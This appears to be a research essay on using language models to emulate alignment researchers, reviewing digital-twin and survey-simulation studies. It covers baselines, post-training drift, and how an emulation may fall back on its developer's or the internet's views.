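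Estimates from individual researchers have the same problem. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from people who have worked at leading labs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% without specifying a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these would be meaningless, and a tester who treated one as the field's view could make the emulation look close to that view or far from it, depending on which they picked.

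A tester can tell the fallbacks apart by asking everyone the same questions, word for word, and asking many of them. Suppose that, on any one question, personal quirks and random variation typically shift an answer by 1 in log-odds, while the field and the assistant differ by 0.7. The tester then learns little from a single answer. If the errors are independent, averaging over 25 questions cuts the typical error to 1/√25, or 0.2, which makes the 0.7 gap easy to see. The field should be more worried than the assistant on some questions and less worried on others. Otherwise, an emulation that is gloomy about everything would look like a member of a gloomy field.

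### Where to get a field reference

A tester could build such a set of questions for alignment fairly easily from an existing survey. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report how about 125 alignment researchers rated statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The anonymized data are public, so a tester could give an emulation the same statements and compare its ratings with the distribution of the researchers' ratings. Roughly two-thirds of the researchers supported pausing or slowing AI development. The respondents generally didn't think alignment research was on track to solve the problem, and they were most enthusiastic about interpretability and about evaluations, which are tests of what models can do.

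The survey also asked respondents to predict what other alignment researchers would say. They accurately predicted which research directions their colleagues found promising, but got the field's opinion backwards on some other questions. They predicted that the community would see advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research as incompatible, but it mostly disagreed. They also predicted that most of their colleagues expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years, but most didn't.

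These mistakes are useful to a tester because a field's reputation among its own members probably resembles the impression a model gets from the field's writing. On a question like the one about capabilities, an emulation that gives the predicted answer is probably relying on that reputation, and one that gives the actual answer is closer to the real consensus. This is an extrapolation, since Berg and colleagues didn't test any models. Their survey is also imperfect, since nearly all the respondents came through a post on LessWrong, most were under 30, and opinions about AGI timelines have had more than two years to change. Ideally, a tester would put the same questions to a fresh sample of the field and the emulation on the same day.

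### Accuracy that comes from the average answer

Suppose the researcher privately answers 100 yes-or-no questions, and her emulation matches 80 of her answers. If the majority view in her field matches 82 of them, someone who had never read her work could have done better by giving the majority view every time.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, show how often this happens with simulated survey respondents. They reviewed 77 papers on using language models in place of people. Only six of those that applied such predictions compared them with each participant's answers across several questions, and none of the six checked whether the model did better than a guess at the average. Ahn and colleagues ran this check on four public datasets: Twin-2K-500, which surveys 2,058 people on personality, thinking and economic preferences; data from 19 follow-up studies that used "digital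 twins" of people from the same pool; a collection of 210 social science experiments; and a 2016 American political survey.

Each answer can be split into two parts. The item mean is the average human answer to the question, and the deviation is how far the person's own answer lies above or below it. A baseline that used no information about the individual and always predicted the other participants' average answer was more accurate than the language model in all four datasets, by between 1.1 and 2.9 points on a 100-point scale. In the digital twin studies, for instance, the baseline scored 76.9 and the model scored 75.8.

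The team then looked only at deviations from the average, which a guess at the average can't predict. The model explained between 1.8% and 10.8% of their variance. It did get a little information from each person's description. When the team shuffled the model's predictions among the participants in the digital twin studies, the share explained fell from 4.44% to almost nothing.

Ahn and colleagues found that 61.2% of the variance in people's deviations was stable over time, so the deviations are not mostly random noise that no model could predict. They measured this using questions that the Twin-2K-500 participants had answered twice, about four weeks apart. Only 6.4 percentage points of the stable part came from a person's general tendency to give higher or lower answers than others. The other 54.8 points were specific to the person and the question, as when someone who is otherwise typical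 loves jazz. A participant's earlier answers recovered 58% of this question-specific part, while the language model recovered about 10%.

On a topic she hasn't written about, an emulated researcher most needs that question-specific part. Ahn and colleagues point out that a description of a person can help with this part only if it is relevant to the question. The model recovered 13.4 percentage points of the variance in deviations on ten items about support for policies, but 0.4 on 29 other items, although people's answers to those were nearly as individual.

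Adding detail to the description helped a bit in the digital twin studies, where the share of deviations explained rose from 0.10% with an empty persona to 2.19% with demographic information and 4.44% with the participant's full survey record. Fine-tuning one model widened the spread of its answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the fine-tuned model recovered less of the question-specific part than the original, 1.71 points against 4.31. A fine-tuned emulation might therefore seem to have more opinions of its own without those opinions being any closer to the researcher's.

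The retest can mislead in the same way. In Twin-2K-500, participants reproduced their own earlier answers with an accuracy of 81.6 out of 100, and the model scored 72.7, which is 89% as good. By the same calculation, guessing the average answer scores 92.6%, so reporting that an emulation is "89% as consistent as the person" shows very little. The right test is to subtract the field's average from every answer, both the researcher's and the emulation's, and then check whether the remainders match.

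For an emulated researcher, the equivalent of shuffling is to emulate several people from the same field. If the emulation of one interpretability researcher predicts her colleagues' answers as well as it predicts hers, it is an emulation of the field. The survey participants had also written far less than a typical researcher, and a large archive of papers may reveal more than survey records do. But the language model didn't use all the information in the survey records. A simple statistical method trained on the same records explained 9.0% of the deviations in the digital twin studies and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, compared with 4.4% and 5.3% for the language model. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the statistical method was also trained on other participants' answers to each question.

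### When the model's default resembles the population

An emulation can also beat a guess based on the population without using any information about the person, if the model's default answers happen to suit the people in the test. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, checked for this by using two kinds of baseline in one experiment. They gave four language models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had each model answer a 60-question personality test as each person. They then compared the results with the person's real scores on five traits, each measured from 1 to 5.

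One baseline drew each score at random from the distribution in an earlier survey of over 130,000 people. The other, an empty persona, was the same language model answering the test without any posts. For openness to experience, GPT-4 missed people's real scores by 0.50 on average when it had their posts, and a small model called Gemma missed by 0.49. Both beat the population baseline, which missed by 0.68. But Gemma missed by only 0.47 without posts, so its advantage over the population baseline did not come from information about the people it was imitating. The posts did help GPT-4, whose error without them was 0.58.

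The random draw was also a fairly easy baseline to beat. If the people in the test had followed the same bell curve as the earlier survey, always guessing the survey's average would have given an error about 30% smaller than drawing scores at random. Di Cursi and colleagues also included the average as a baseline, but treated the random draw as the main one.

GPT-4's error on openness was about 0.2 for the quarter of people with the highest scores and 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest. Most people scored high, with a median of 4.25, so a model that tends to predict that everyone is open-minded would have a low average error while getting the least open-minded people badly wrong. In general, the models did better on people near the middle of a trait and tended toward typical answers for people at the extremes. Giving the models more of a person's writing didn't reliably help.

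Even when the team gave the models a person's true scores and asked them to answer accordingly, only GPT-4 did so convincingly, and mainly on two of the five traits. If this carries over to researchers, an emulation can return to its default even on a question the record settles, which is another reason to include such questions in the test. The result may not hold for current models, since three of the four tested were small and GPT-4 is old.

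For an emulated researcher, the population is her field and the default is the house view. Both now put the probability of catastrophe at 10%, so an emulation of someone who privately believes 10% will look very accurate even if it captures nothing specific to her. The researchers worth testing are those who would say 1% or 60%. A tester should report the errors for them separately and run the empty persona on the same questions, because an emulation that always gives moderate answers would score well on an average over mostly moderate people.

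## The assistant's own views as the fallback

An emulation that runs on a post-trained assistant can always fall back on the assistant's own views. The best evidence that models do this comes from research on ordinary Americans. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 studies on a panel of people and on a "digital twin" of each person, and compared the two on 164 preregistered outcomes. Ahn and colleagues later found that a guess at the average answer beat the model in these studies. Peng and colleagues also measured how far each twin had moved from the model's default.

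### The digital twin experiment

Each twin was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a very long prompt containing one person's answers to about 500 questions on personality, thinking skills, economic preferences and background. The people and their twins then took part in further studies on subjects such as privacy, luxury goods, news and hiring. Some repeated published experiments. Others were new, so the model can't have memorized their results.

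Peng and colleagues scored accuracy as one minus the typical gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the answer scale. A twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a seven-point scale is off by one-sixth and scores 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, but personas with little or no information about the person scored nearly as well. The review of the experiment in *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) lists scores of 0.746 for a persona with only 14 demographic facts, 0.734 for an empty persona, and 0.629 for random answers.

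The team also measured the average distance between sets of answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The twins' answers were 0.252 away from those of the people they were imitating, 0.175 away from the empty persona's, and only 0.132 away from those of the personas with only demographic facts. For a researcher, the equivalent of those last personas is the field-only persona, so the result suggests that an emulation of her would mostly give the assistant's own answers, adjusted toward the assistant's idea of people like her.

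The comparison between 0.175 and 0.252 is a bit less damning than it sounds. When people from the same panel were retested, on a different set of questions from the ones used here, they differed from their own earlier answers by about 0.18. The numbers are more useful for judging how much the personal record helped. The record changed the model's answers by 0.175 on average, although some of that is random variation between runs, and brought them only 0.014 closer to the person's. If 0.18 is about as close as anyone could get, the record closed roughly a sixth of the gap it could have closed.

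The record was more useful for ranking people. Across the 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the twins' answers and the humans' was about 0.20, and it was positive for 157 of them. On one question, about feeling a lack of control, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people who rate themselves 2 and 4. Demographic personas might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. The full twins rank the two people correctly, but each answer is still off by one point. Similarly, emulations of two alignment researchers could correctly show which one worries more about AI and still get both of their views wrong.

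These studies are a fair stand-in for questions on which the record is silent, because the records contained little information about the answers. Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard machine learning method, to predict the answers in each study from people's full records. Even when trained on the answers of 650 participants, its predictions had a correlation of less than 0.29 with the other participants' answers. The twins did about as well as XGBoost trained on 180 participants, which is respectable for a model that hadn't seen anyone's answers to the new questions. So the model was using some of the information in the records and falling back for the rest.

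Changing the setup didn't help much. The team tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the panel's earlier answers. The original model, run at the setting that makes its answers least random, still did best, with a correlation of 0.232.

Kinzinger and Hartmann got much better results with a different kind of record. They built twins of 500 people from a German household survey that has run for decades, and tested them on 183 of its questions that the twins hadn't seen. The best correlation was 0.59, and the twins improved as the prompt included more of the person's answers, with diminishing returns. Because the test questions came from the same survey as the record, many of them were probably similar to questions already answered in the prompt. That would explain most of the difference between the two experiments. A model can use a record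 that bears on the question, and an emulated researcher has a lot to draw on in her own specialty but less outside it.

### Which way the answers drift

Peng and colleagues found that the twins differed from their human counterparts in consistent directions, which suggests that the model's default is more than noise. The twins were more likely to believe that people are fair and can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone. They viewed people who donate to both political parties more favorably. They were also more positive about technology, seeing it as a safe tool under human control. For instance, they were more accepting of algorithms in hiring and found targeted online advertising less intrusive.

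That last tendency would seriously distort an emulated alignment researcher, whose work may well begin from the worry that advanced AI won't stay under human control. It is uncertain whether the tendency extends that far, since an opinion about hiring software is very different from an opinion about superhuman AI. When Kauk asked models directly about catastrophe, their typical estimate was 10%, which is hardly optimistic.

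The twins were also too rational and too well informed. On questions with a correct answer, they tended to know it even when the people they emulated didn't. They failed to reproduce the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse option makes a similar, better option more popular. They showed a strong tendency to stick with a preselected option in a famous experiment but none in a new one, probably because the published result of the famous experiment was in the training data. An emulation of a researcher might likewise know papers she has never read and avoid mistakes she makes. This is an improvement for some purposes, but it makes the emulation a worse guide to what she would say.

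People aren't good at anticipating these distortions. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly academics and managers, to predict the average results of five of the experiments for both the humans and the twins. The observed effect fell within the range of their predictions in all five experiments for the humans, but in only two for the twins.

Peng and colleagues leave open where the drift comes from. It could come from the text the model learned from, the human feedback that shaped it afterwards, or the instructions a company gives it. Their experiment used only post-trained models, so it can't separate these causes. If the cause is the pretraining text, a twin's default is closer to general internet opinion than to the developer's views, even though the empty persona gives the same answer either way.

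### Post-training as the source

The natural way to separate the two is to ask a base model and its post-trained version the same questions. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, did this for three model families (Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B) with policy questions from two large surveys of American voters. They ran each model five times with the answer options in one order and five times in the other. They took its most common answer to each question and used those answers to place the model on the same left-to-right scale as the voters. On the 2022 scale, self-described strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.

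The base models' scores were all within about a point of voters who lean toward neither party, except for Llama's −1.73 on the 2022 questions. After post-training, all three families moved left, ending up near the strong Democrats, at around −2.75. Qwen moved 3.4 points, Falcon 2.9 and Llama 1.0. The pattern was the same on the 2024 questions.

This also suggests that post-training does more than narrow a model's answers, since narrowing can't change which answer is most common. Aldahoul and colleagues scored only the most common answers, so post-training must have changed Qwen's usual answer on many questions to move its score 3.4 points.

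The evidence covers only three model families and American politics, and a base model that half understands a survey might score near the center because its answers are muddled. Aldahoul and colleagues dropped a fourth family, Mistral Nemo, because its base model always picked whichever option came first. The three base models they kept mostly gave the same answer in both orders, which suggests they were responding to the questions. But their answers were a nearly even mix of left and right, at least as inconsistent as the median voter's, while the post-trained versions were about as consistent as strong partisans. Post-training seems to have given the models something more like a set of political views.

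Asking the assistant to play a generic role doesn't remove its own views. In their main experiment, Aldahoul and colleagues told 43 models to pretend to be an American voter, then repeated the questions without asking them to pretend. Among the 33 models that took a stance on at least half of the questions under every wording, the two sets of answers agreed about as well as when the team had only reworded the original instruction. Even when the models were asked to answer as language models, agreement stayed fairly high among those that still answered most of the questions. If a builder writes "you are an alignment researcher" and provides no record, the answers may likewise reflect the assistant's own views.

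Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found a similar effect on behavior. They collected transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments with over 208,000 participants, and measured how much probability models gave to what each person did. In one experiment, people had to judge whether "seaplane" and "westscheme" were English words. In three model families, post-training nearly always made the predictions worse. The effect was largest in experiments on language and reasoning, and they suggest that training a model to reason correctly overwrites the human shortcuts and biases that the base model had learned. That would explain the overly rational twins.

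The average effect was small, between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations depending on the kind of post-training, but it grew with each generation of Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models became better at predicting people. Narrowing can't be the whole explanation here either, because the post-trained models also matched people's choices less often. Adding facts about the participant to the prompt made almost no difference.

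The problem seems to be what companies train for, rather than further training itself. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a Llama model that Binz had earlier helped fine-tune on human choices in experiments. It predicted people better than its base model did, even on tasks it hadn't seen. But training a model on human preferences doesn't make it behave like a human, and can make it behave less like one, according to *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026). People reward an assistant for the answers they would like to get, which often differ from the answers they would give.

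### How much assistants agree with one another

House views would matter less if they differed from one assistant to another, because a builder could then emulate the same researcher on models from several companies and treat any agreement between them as a sign that the answer came from her record.

Unfortunately, assistants share a lot of views. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models from six companies a survey about human nature, knowledge, morality and society. The survey had 42 questions with 119 possible positions in total, and each model took it ten times. For 53 of the positions, either every model chose the position every time or no model ever did. All the models held, for example, that people are both rational and irrational, that society is unjust, and that humans should live in harmony with nature.

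Unanimity is easier to reach than it sounds because it includes options that no model picked, and there are no figures for how people would answer this survey. The eight models also share much of their training data and methods, so their answers aren't independent. They disagreed on some matters, such as whether morality has a source beyond the human world. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, both from Chinese companies, endorsed collectivism. On average, a model's answer to a question differed from its own earlier answer 13% of the time and from another model's 22% of the time. Switching an emulation to another company's model therefore changes some of the fallback, but perhaps not much of it.

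A second survey, which does have human figures, measures how good, safe, enticing and alive the world seems to respondents. The models scored below the human average on all four scales, and they varied less than people do. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 3.1 70B was mostly within the human range, while the post-trained version was lower on three of the four scales. They suggest this may be because a model trained to look out for harm in people's requests comes to describe the world as more harmful.

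This conflicts somewhat with the trusting twins in Peng and colleagues' experiment. The surveys asked about different things, and someone can think both that most people are trustworthy and that the world is dangerous. The models differ too. Still, the conflict is a reason not to assume that house views have a single direction, such as optimism, that a builder could subtract from an emulation's answers.

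Lopez-Sola and colleagues also tried one-sentence prompts, such as "You are a philosopher." These barely changed the models' views of how good and safe the world is, but they shifted many positions on the other survey. The number of shifted positions depended on the role. The philosopher prompt moved relatively few, and a prompt about a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes moved the most. A long conversation changed the answers to both surveys. After two copies of a model had exchanged 60 messages on any topic, the model's answers moved toward the human range on all four scales. An emulation's fallback may therefore change during a long interview, so a tester who plans one should run the empty persona through a conversation of the same length before treating its answers as the house view.

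Models also tend to agree on matters where nobody has a stake. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to give one-word answers to 96 requests, eight times each. When he asked for a tree, 95% of the answers were "oak". When he asked for any word at all, 46% were "serendipity". People's answers were less concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories for which he had human data.

These defaults don't simply mirror the web. Among the answers the models gave in each category, their favorite was the most common word in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories. In models whose developers had published intermediate versions, the largest single step toward the shared answers came with supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model from examples of good responses. Parikh cites other work suggesting that this step amplifies existing defaults rather than creating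 them, so some of the preference may already exist in the base model. Questions about trees are very different from questions about AI policy, but if models from more than twenty companies settle on the same arbitrary answers, emulations of one researcher on several of those models could agree on something she has never thought about.

### Letting a model fill in the biography

A builder who notices gaps in a researcher's record might ask a model to fill them, for example by writing a paragraph on her likely values or guessing her politics from her career. People who simulate the public commonly do this, because census data includes someone's age, sex, race and state but not what they care about.

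Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested how model-written detail changes the answers. They started with 1,000 personas per US state, based only on census facts. A model first added income, education and occupation, then political views, personality and hobbies, and in the most elaborate version wrote a free-form life story. The researchers then asked models how each persona would vote in past presidential elections.

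The census facts alone gave results closest to the real ones. In the main experiment, which used Llama 3.1 70B both to write the personas and to answer for them, the simulated voters moved further left as the model wrote more about them. With full life stories, the Democrats won every state in 2024. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections also drifted left, although the real results must have been in the training data. Instructions to remain neutral made little difference, and the pattern held when one model wrote the personas and another answered for them. The team also asked about climate, shopping, education, entertainment and technology, but had no human answers for comparison. These answers also became more progressive as the personas became more detailed, with the invented people increasingly preferring an expensive environmentally friendly car to a cheaper ordinary one.

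In theory, it isn't obvious that this should happen. If b stands for a possible biography, the rules of probability give:

P(yes | record) = Σ P(yes | record, b) · P(b | record)

A perfectly consistent model would give the same answers on average whether or not it first wrote a biography and then answered as the person in it. The drift means models aren't consistent in this way. They write biographies of one sort of person more often than their direct answers imply.

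Suppose that the emulation of the interpretability researcher supports a compute cap 53% of the time, as in the earlier example. The builder has the model write a description of her outlook. It could make her a pragmatist who is wary of regulation, in which case the emulation says yes 30% of the time, or a firm believer in precaution, in which case it says yes 90% of the time. To keep the overall figure at 53%, the model would have to write the pragmatist about 62% of the time. If the assistant finds the pragmatist a more congenial character and writes her 90% of the time, the figure falls to 36%. (These numbers are invented, and the real drift could go either way.)

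The builder will probably also write just one biography and keep it, so the emulation will treat a guess as part of the record. It will answer with more confidence, and its answers will match the supplied material if anyone checks. Shortening the real record seems much safer. Peng and colleagues found that a summary a tenth as long as the full set of answers worked about as well, but their summary condensed what people had reported and added nothing about their unknown opinions.

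### The developer's position in the researcher's voice

The company behind a model has no particular interest in the answers of most people someone might want to simulate. Alignment researchers are an exception, because AI companies have views on how dangerous AI is, who should build it and how people should oversee it. Some companies train their models on those views.

Anthropic's constitution is unusually explicit about the assistant's own views. Askell and colleagues call AI possibly one of the "most world-altering and potentially dangerous technologies in human history", and they explain why Anthropic builds it anyway. The constitution also covers several questions that alignment researchers debate. The third column below gives an objection that a researcher might raise to each position.

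| Question for an emulated researcher | Position in the constitution | A possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| Should safety-focused companies build the most advanced AI? | Yes, if powerful AI is coming regardless | Another strong competitor makes everyone go faster |
| Does a safety-focused company's commercial success help? | Yes, it pays for research and brings influence over policy and industry norms | Commercial pressure changes what the company considers safe |
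| Should an AI accept human correction even when it is confident that the correction is wrong? | For now it shouldn't undermine appropriate oversight, because training may have given it flawed values | The people in charge may have worse values than the AI |
| Should developers give AI strict rules or cultivate good judgment? | Mostly judgment, with a few firm rules | Outsiders can check rules much more easily |
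| How much does humanity have to get right? | Not everything, but it has to avoid mistakes it can't recover from | The first serious mistake may be one of those |

The preference for judgment over rules is a choice of alignment strategy. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), a short Bloomberg report, describes it as a shift from rigid rules toward reasoning from principles. The constitution explains its conclusions because Askell and colleagues want Claude to understand the reasoning and ideally agree with it. An assistant trained this way should be able to argue fluently for the company's positions, which makes those positions harder to spot when they appear in someone else's voice.

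From here on the argument is inference. When the researcher's record doesn't settle one of these questions, an emulation that runs on Claude may fall back on Anthropic's position and express it in her vocabulary. For example, if asked whether an AI should resist a shutdown it believes is a mistake, the emulation might say that it shouldn't, at least until we have better ways to verify an AI's values, and then mention her interpretability work as one such way. That may well be her view, but she might instead think that an AI that defers to its developer is only as safe as the developer, and a reader couldn't tell from the answer which view is hers.

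The evidence for this inference varies by step. The twin experiments show that a model stays close to its default when the record contains almost nothing on a question, though they used other companies' models and ordinary survey respondents. Anthropic trains Claude with the constitution, but Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the model's behavior may not always match it, and the document covers only Claude models for general use. It is also unclear how much these positions affect the model's answers to questions the constitution doesn't address. Askell and colleagues believe that training even a narrow behavior often changes a model's broader idea of who it is. If so, training on human oversight could influence what an emulation concludes about compute caps, although none of the positions in the table is about caps.

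A more innocent reading is also possible. Some of the people who wrote the constitution work on AI risk themselves, and many alignment researchers would accept much of it. Anthropic's view and the field's consensus on the importance of human oversight may largely coincide, in which case falling back on either would be similarly harmless. Only questions on which the company and much of the field disagree, such as whether Anthropic should be building frontier models at all, could reveal a difference.

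A direct test would be to give assistants from different developers the same record and the same questions. If the emulations disagree, at least some of the answers must come from the models. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the answers come from the record, because assistants share defaults. The tester should include lesser-known researchers who publicly oppose the developer's strategy, hide the passages where they say so, and check whether the emulation still infers their opposition from the rest of their work.

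This fallback matters most when a company uses emulated researchers to review its own safety plans. The company might emulate five outside experts with different records and find that they all have reservations about the details but accept the basic strategy. If their records didn't cover that strategy, all five may have given the view of the company's own assistant.

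## General internet opinion as the fallback

When the personal record doesn't cover a question, an emulation that runs on a base model continues the text in whatever way its training data make likely, because it has no views trained in by a developer to fall back on. It is more likely to express a view that takes up more of the data. The number of people who hold a view matters only through how much they write.

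### Opinions weighted by text

Suppose 600 people in a group of 1,000 favor a compute cap and 400 oppose it, so a poll would report 60% support. Each supporter has written two posts about caps. The opponents are angrier and have written seven each. The share of posts in favor is then:

(600 × 2) / (600 × 2 + 400 × 7) = 0.30

The numbers are invented, but a gap like this could occur on any subject that one side cares about more. People who never post don't affect the result, an article that many sites copied may count several times, and an opinion from 2009 can count as much as one from last year.

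Kang's (2026) dissertation, *User Simulation via Language Models*, describes a base model as a "mixture of voices". This is the earlier weighted sum of speakers, extended from four speakers to every kind of author in the training data. If the prompt is only a question, the mixture still includes nearly everyone who might write an answer to it.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) took large random samples from the pretraining data of three open models (OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia) and used other language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of the documents were left- or right-leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to 1, depending on the dataset, and the true ratio may be higher because the labelers missed left-leaning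 documents more often.

The team then asked the models about 239 statements from European voting guides and compared their positions on eight issues, such as migration and welfare, with the positions in their training data. The correlation was 0.92 for the base version of OLMo 3 and 0.88 for Falcon 2. It was 0.66 for Pythia, which was not statistically significant, partly because Pythia gave many unusable answers. Eight issues is a small sample, and the result is only an association because Ceron and colleagues didn't change the training data to see whether the models' positions changed too. The base models' positions were also fairly weak, which may be why Aldahoul and colleagues, using American questions and other models, placed most base models near the political center.

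The datasets' positions on the eight issues were also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, although the team had chosen three models whose training data didn't overlap. A builder who switches base models may therefore get much the same fallback.

### Whose opinions, or nobody's?

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) made the best-known early attempt to identify whose views a model's answers reflect, in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from public surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, and gave them to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They recorded the probability each model gave to each answer letter, then compared these probabilities with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

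The base models were closest to people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. Santurkar and colleagues suggested that the models had all learned from snapshots of the internet and so imitated similar groups of writers. OpenAI's post-trained models were closer to liberal, wealthy and well-educated people, and one of them gave President Biden an approval rating above 99%.

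The differences between groups were small. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, an OpenAI base model called ada scored 0.833 with people earning under $30,000 and 0.807 with people earning at least $100,000. Later work also offered a more mundane explanation for these differences.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, asked 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey. The models strongly tended to choose whichever answer was labeled A. When the team shuffled the answers and averaged over the orders, the base models gave nearly equal probability to every option, whatever the question. For example, most Americans say they haven't given birth in the past year, but the base models split almost evenly on that question.

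A model that answers at random looks most like whichever group is most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that in the Pew surveys Santurkar and colleagues had used, the low-income, moderate, Protestant and Catholic groups were closest to an even split. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models had seemed to represent badly, were furthest from one. Santurkar and colleagues had repeated their analysis with the answer options in different orders, but that doesn't help if the models' responses to the reordered options are nearly random.

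The base models might still have learned opinions that the test didn't reveal. Choosing a letter is an unnatural way for a text predictor to express a view, and a single multiple-choice question gives it very little evidence about who is answering. So the next step was to let models answer in free text.

### Answering as a person and describing a population

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, did this with the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B, Olmo-3-7B and Olmo-3-32B. They used 59 four-option Pew questions about economics that Americans had answered in September 2019, and ran each question under seven conditions. In one, the model got no information about the respondent. In the other six, the respondent was described as a Democrat, a Republican, very liberal, very conservative, upper-income or Protestant.

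In the first task, the models answered as individual people. A base model continued the transcript of an interview in which the participant had just stated an attribute, such as being a Democrat. A post-trained model was told to answer as someone with that attribute. Each model produced 100 free-text answers per question in each condition, and another language model matched them to the four survey options. This judge agreed with a human annotator on 74% of a sample of 200 responses, which is decent but adds some noise.

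In the second task, the models saw the answer options and stated directly what percentage of the group would choose each one. Grief-Albert and colleagues call the first task emulation and the second estimation, although they emulate anonymous members of a group, not particular people.

The main measure of error was total variation distance, half the sum of the gaps between the model's percentages and the real ones. If people split 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent over four options and the model predicts 25 percent for each, the gaps are 15, 5, 5 and 15 points, so the distance is 20 points, or 0.20. A fifth of the answers would have to change for the two distributions to match.

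| Model | Answering as individuals | Stating the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.263 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.213 |
| Olmo-3-7B, base | 0.248 | 0.278 |
| Olmo-3-7B, post-trained | 0.372 | 0.285 |
| Olmo-3-32B, base | 0.274 | 0.223 |
| Olmo-3-32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.185 |
| Equal guess for every option | 0.271 | 0.271 |

The base models did better at answering as individuals in every pair and under every condition. The post-trained models were generally better at stating the distribution, with the smallest pair a slight exception. Claude Opus 4.6, which the team tested only on stating the distribution, had the lowest error at 0.142. The post-trained Olmo 32B described the public fairly well, with an error of 0.185, but its error more than doubled to 0.427 when it played members of that public, because its answers were too uniform. Across the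 three pairs, the post-trained models' answers had 8 to 14 times as much overlap in two-word phrases as the base models' answers, even at a setting that makes output more random. Grief-Albert and colleagues think the cause may be that an assistant is playing a role, but acknowledge that post-training might simply reduce variety.

The base models' advantage is less impressive next to the equal guess in the last row of the table. By total variation distance, they beat it in only 11 of 21 comparisons, and the largest base model was slightly worse on average. They won 20 of 21 on a measure that also counts how far along the scale a wrong answer falls. So they usually put their answers in the right region of the scale without getting the percentages right.

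All three base models were more accurate than the equal guess for Democrats and for very liberal people, and none were for Republicans or very conservative people. Much of this difference comes from the equal guess rather than from the surplus of left-leaning text. Democrats' answers were more lopsided, so the equal guess had an error of 0.325 for them, compared with 0.250 for Republicans. The base models' errors were only moderately larger for Republicans, at 0.276 to 0.299, compared with 0.237 to 0.260 for Democrats.

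Grief-Albert and colleagues' most useful result for emulating a researcher comes from comparing how far apart each pair of groups was in the real data and in the models' answers. The base models ranked the pairs by distance fairly well, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, but shrank the differences to about 70% of their real size. The post-trained models ranked them less well (0.35 to 0.59) and roughly doubled the differences. A base model told that the speaker is a Democrat moves toward Democrats' answers but seems to keep some of the general population's, while a post-trained model told the same thing produces something closer to a caricature.

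The study covers one subject and three fairly small pairs of models. The models learned from text written up to 2024 or 2025, while the survey dates from 2019, so a model could miss the 2019 answers because public opinion had changed. Outsiders can't check whether the pattern holds for the leading companies' best models, because the companies don't release the base versions.

### Where people agree and where they don't

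Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models on a much wider range of questions in *SIMBENCH*, which combines 20 datasets of human answers covering opinions, moral dilemmas, economic choices and more. The models had to predict how a population's answers would divide. A score of 100 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing that the answers divide equally. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and the best base model scored 15.9.

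They then sorted the questions by how much people disagreed, measured by normalized entropy, which is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if the answers divide evenly. Across 13 pairs of base and post-trained models, post-training helped by up to 40 points on questions with broad agreement. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew (r = −0.942) and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, above which the base models did better. On a yes-or-no question, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24. The invented field in which 80% support a compute cap has an entropy of 0.72, close to the point where the two kinds of model do equally well.

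Part of this pattern may come from the method. Hu and colleagues used answer-letter probabilities for base models but asked post-trained models to state percentages, so the post-trained models were doing the task they are better at. And if a base model's letter probabilities tend toward an even split, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found, it will look good on questions where people are evenly split. The loss of variety still seems to hurt performance. In a separate analysis, Hu and colleagues estimated that post-training added 6.46 points directly and took away 1.74 by making the models' predictions less varied.

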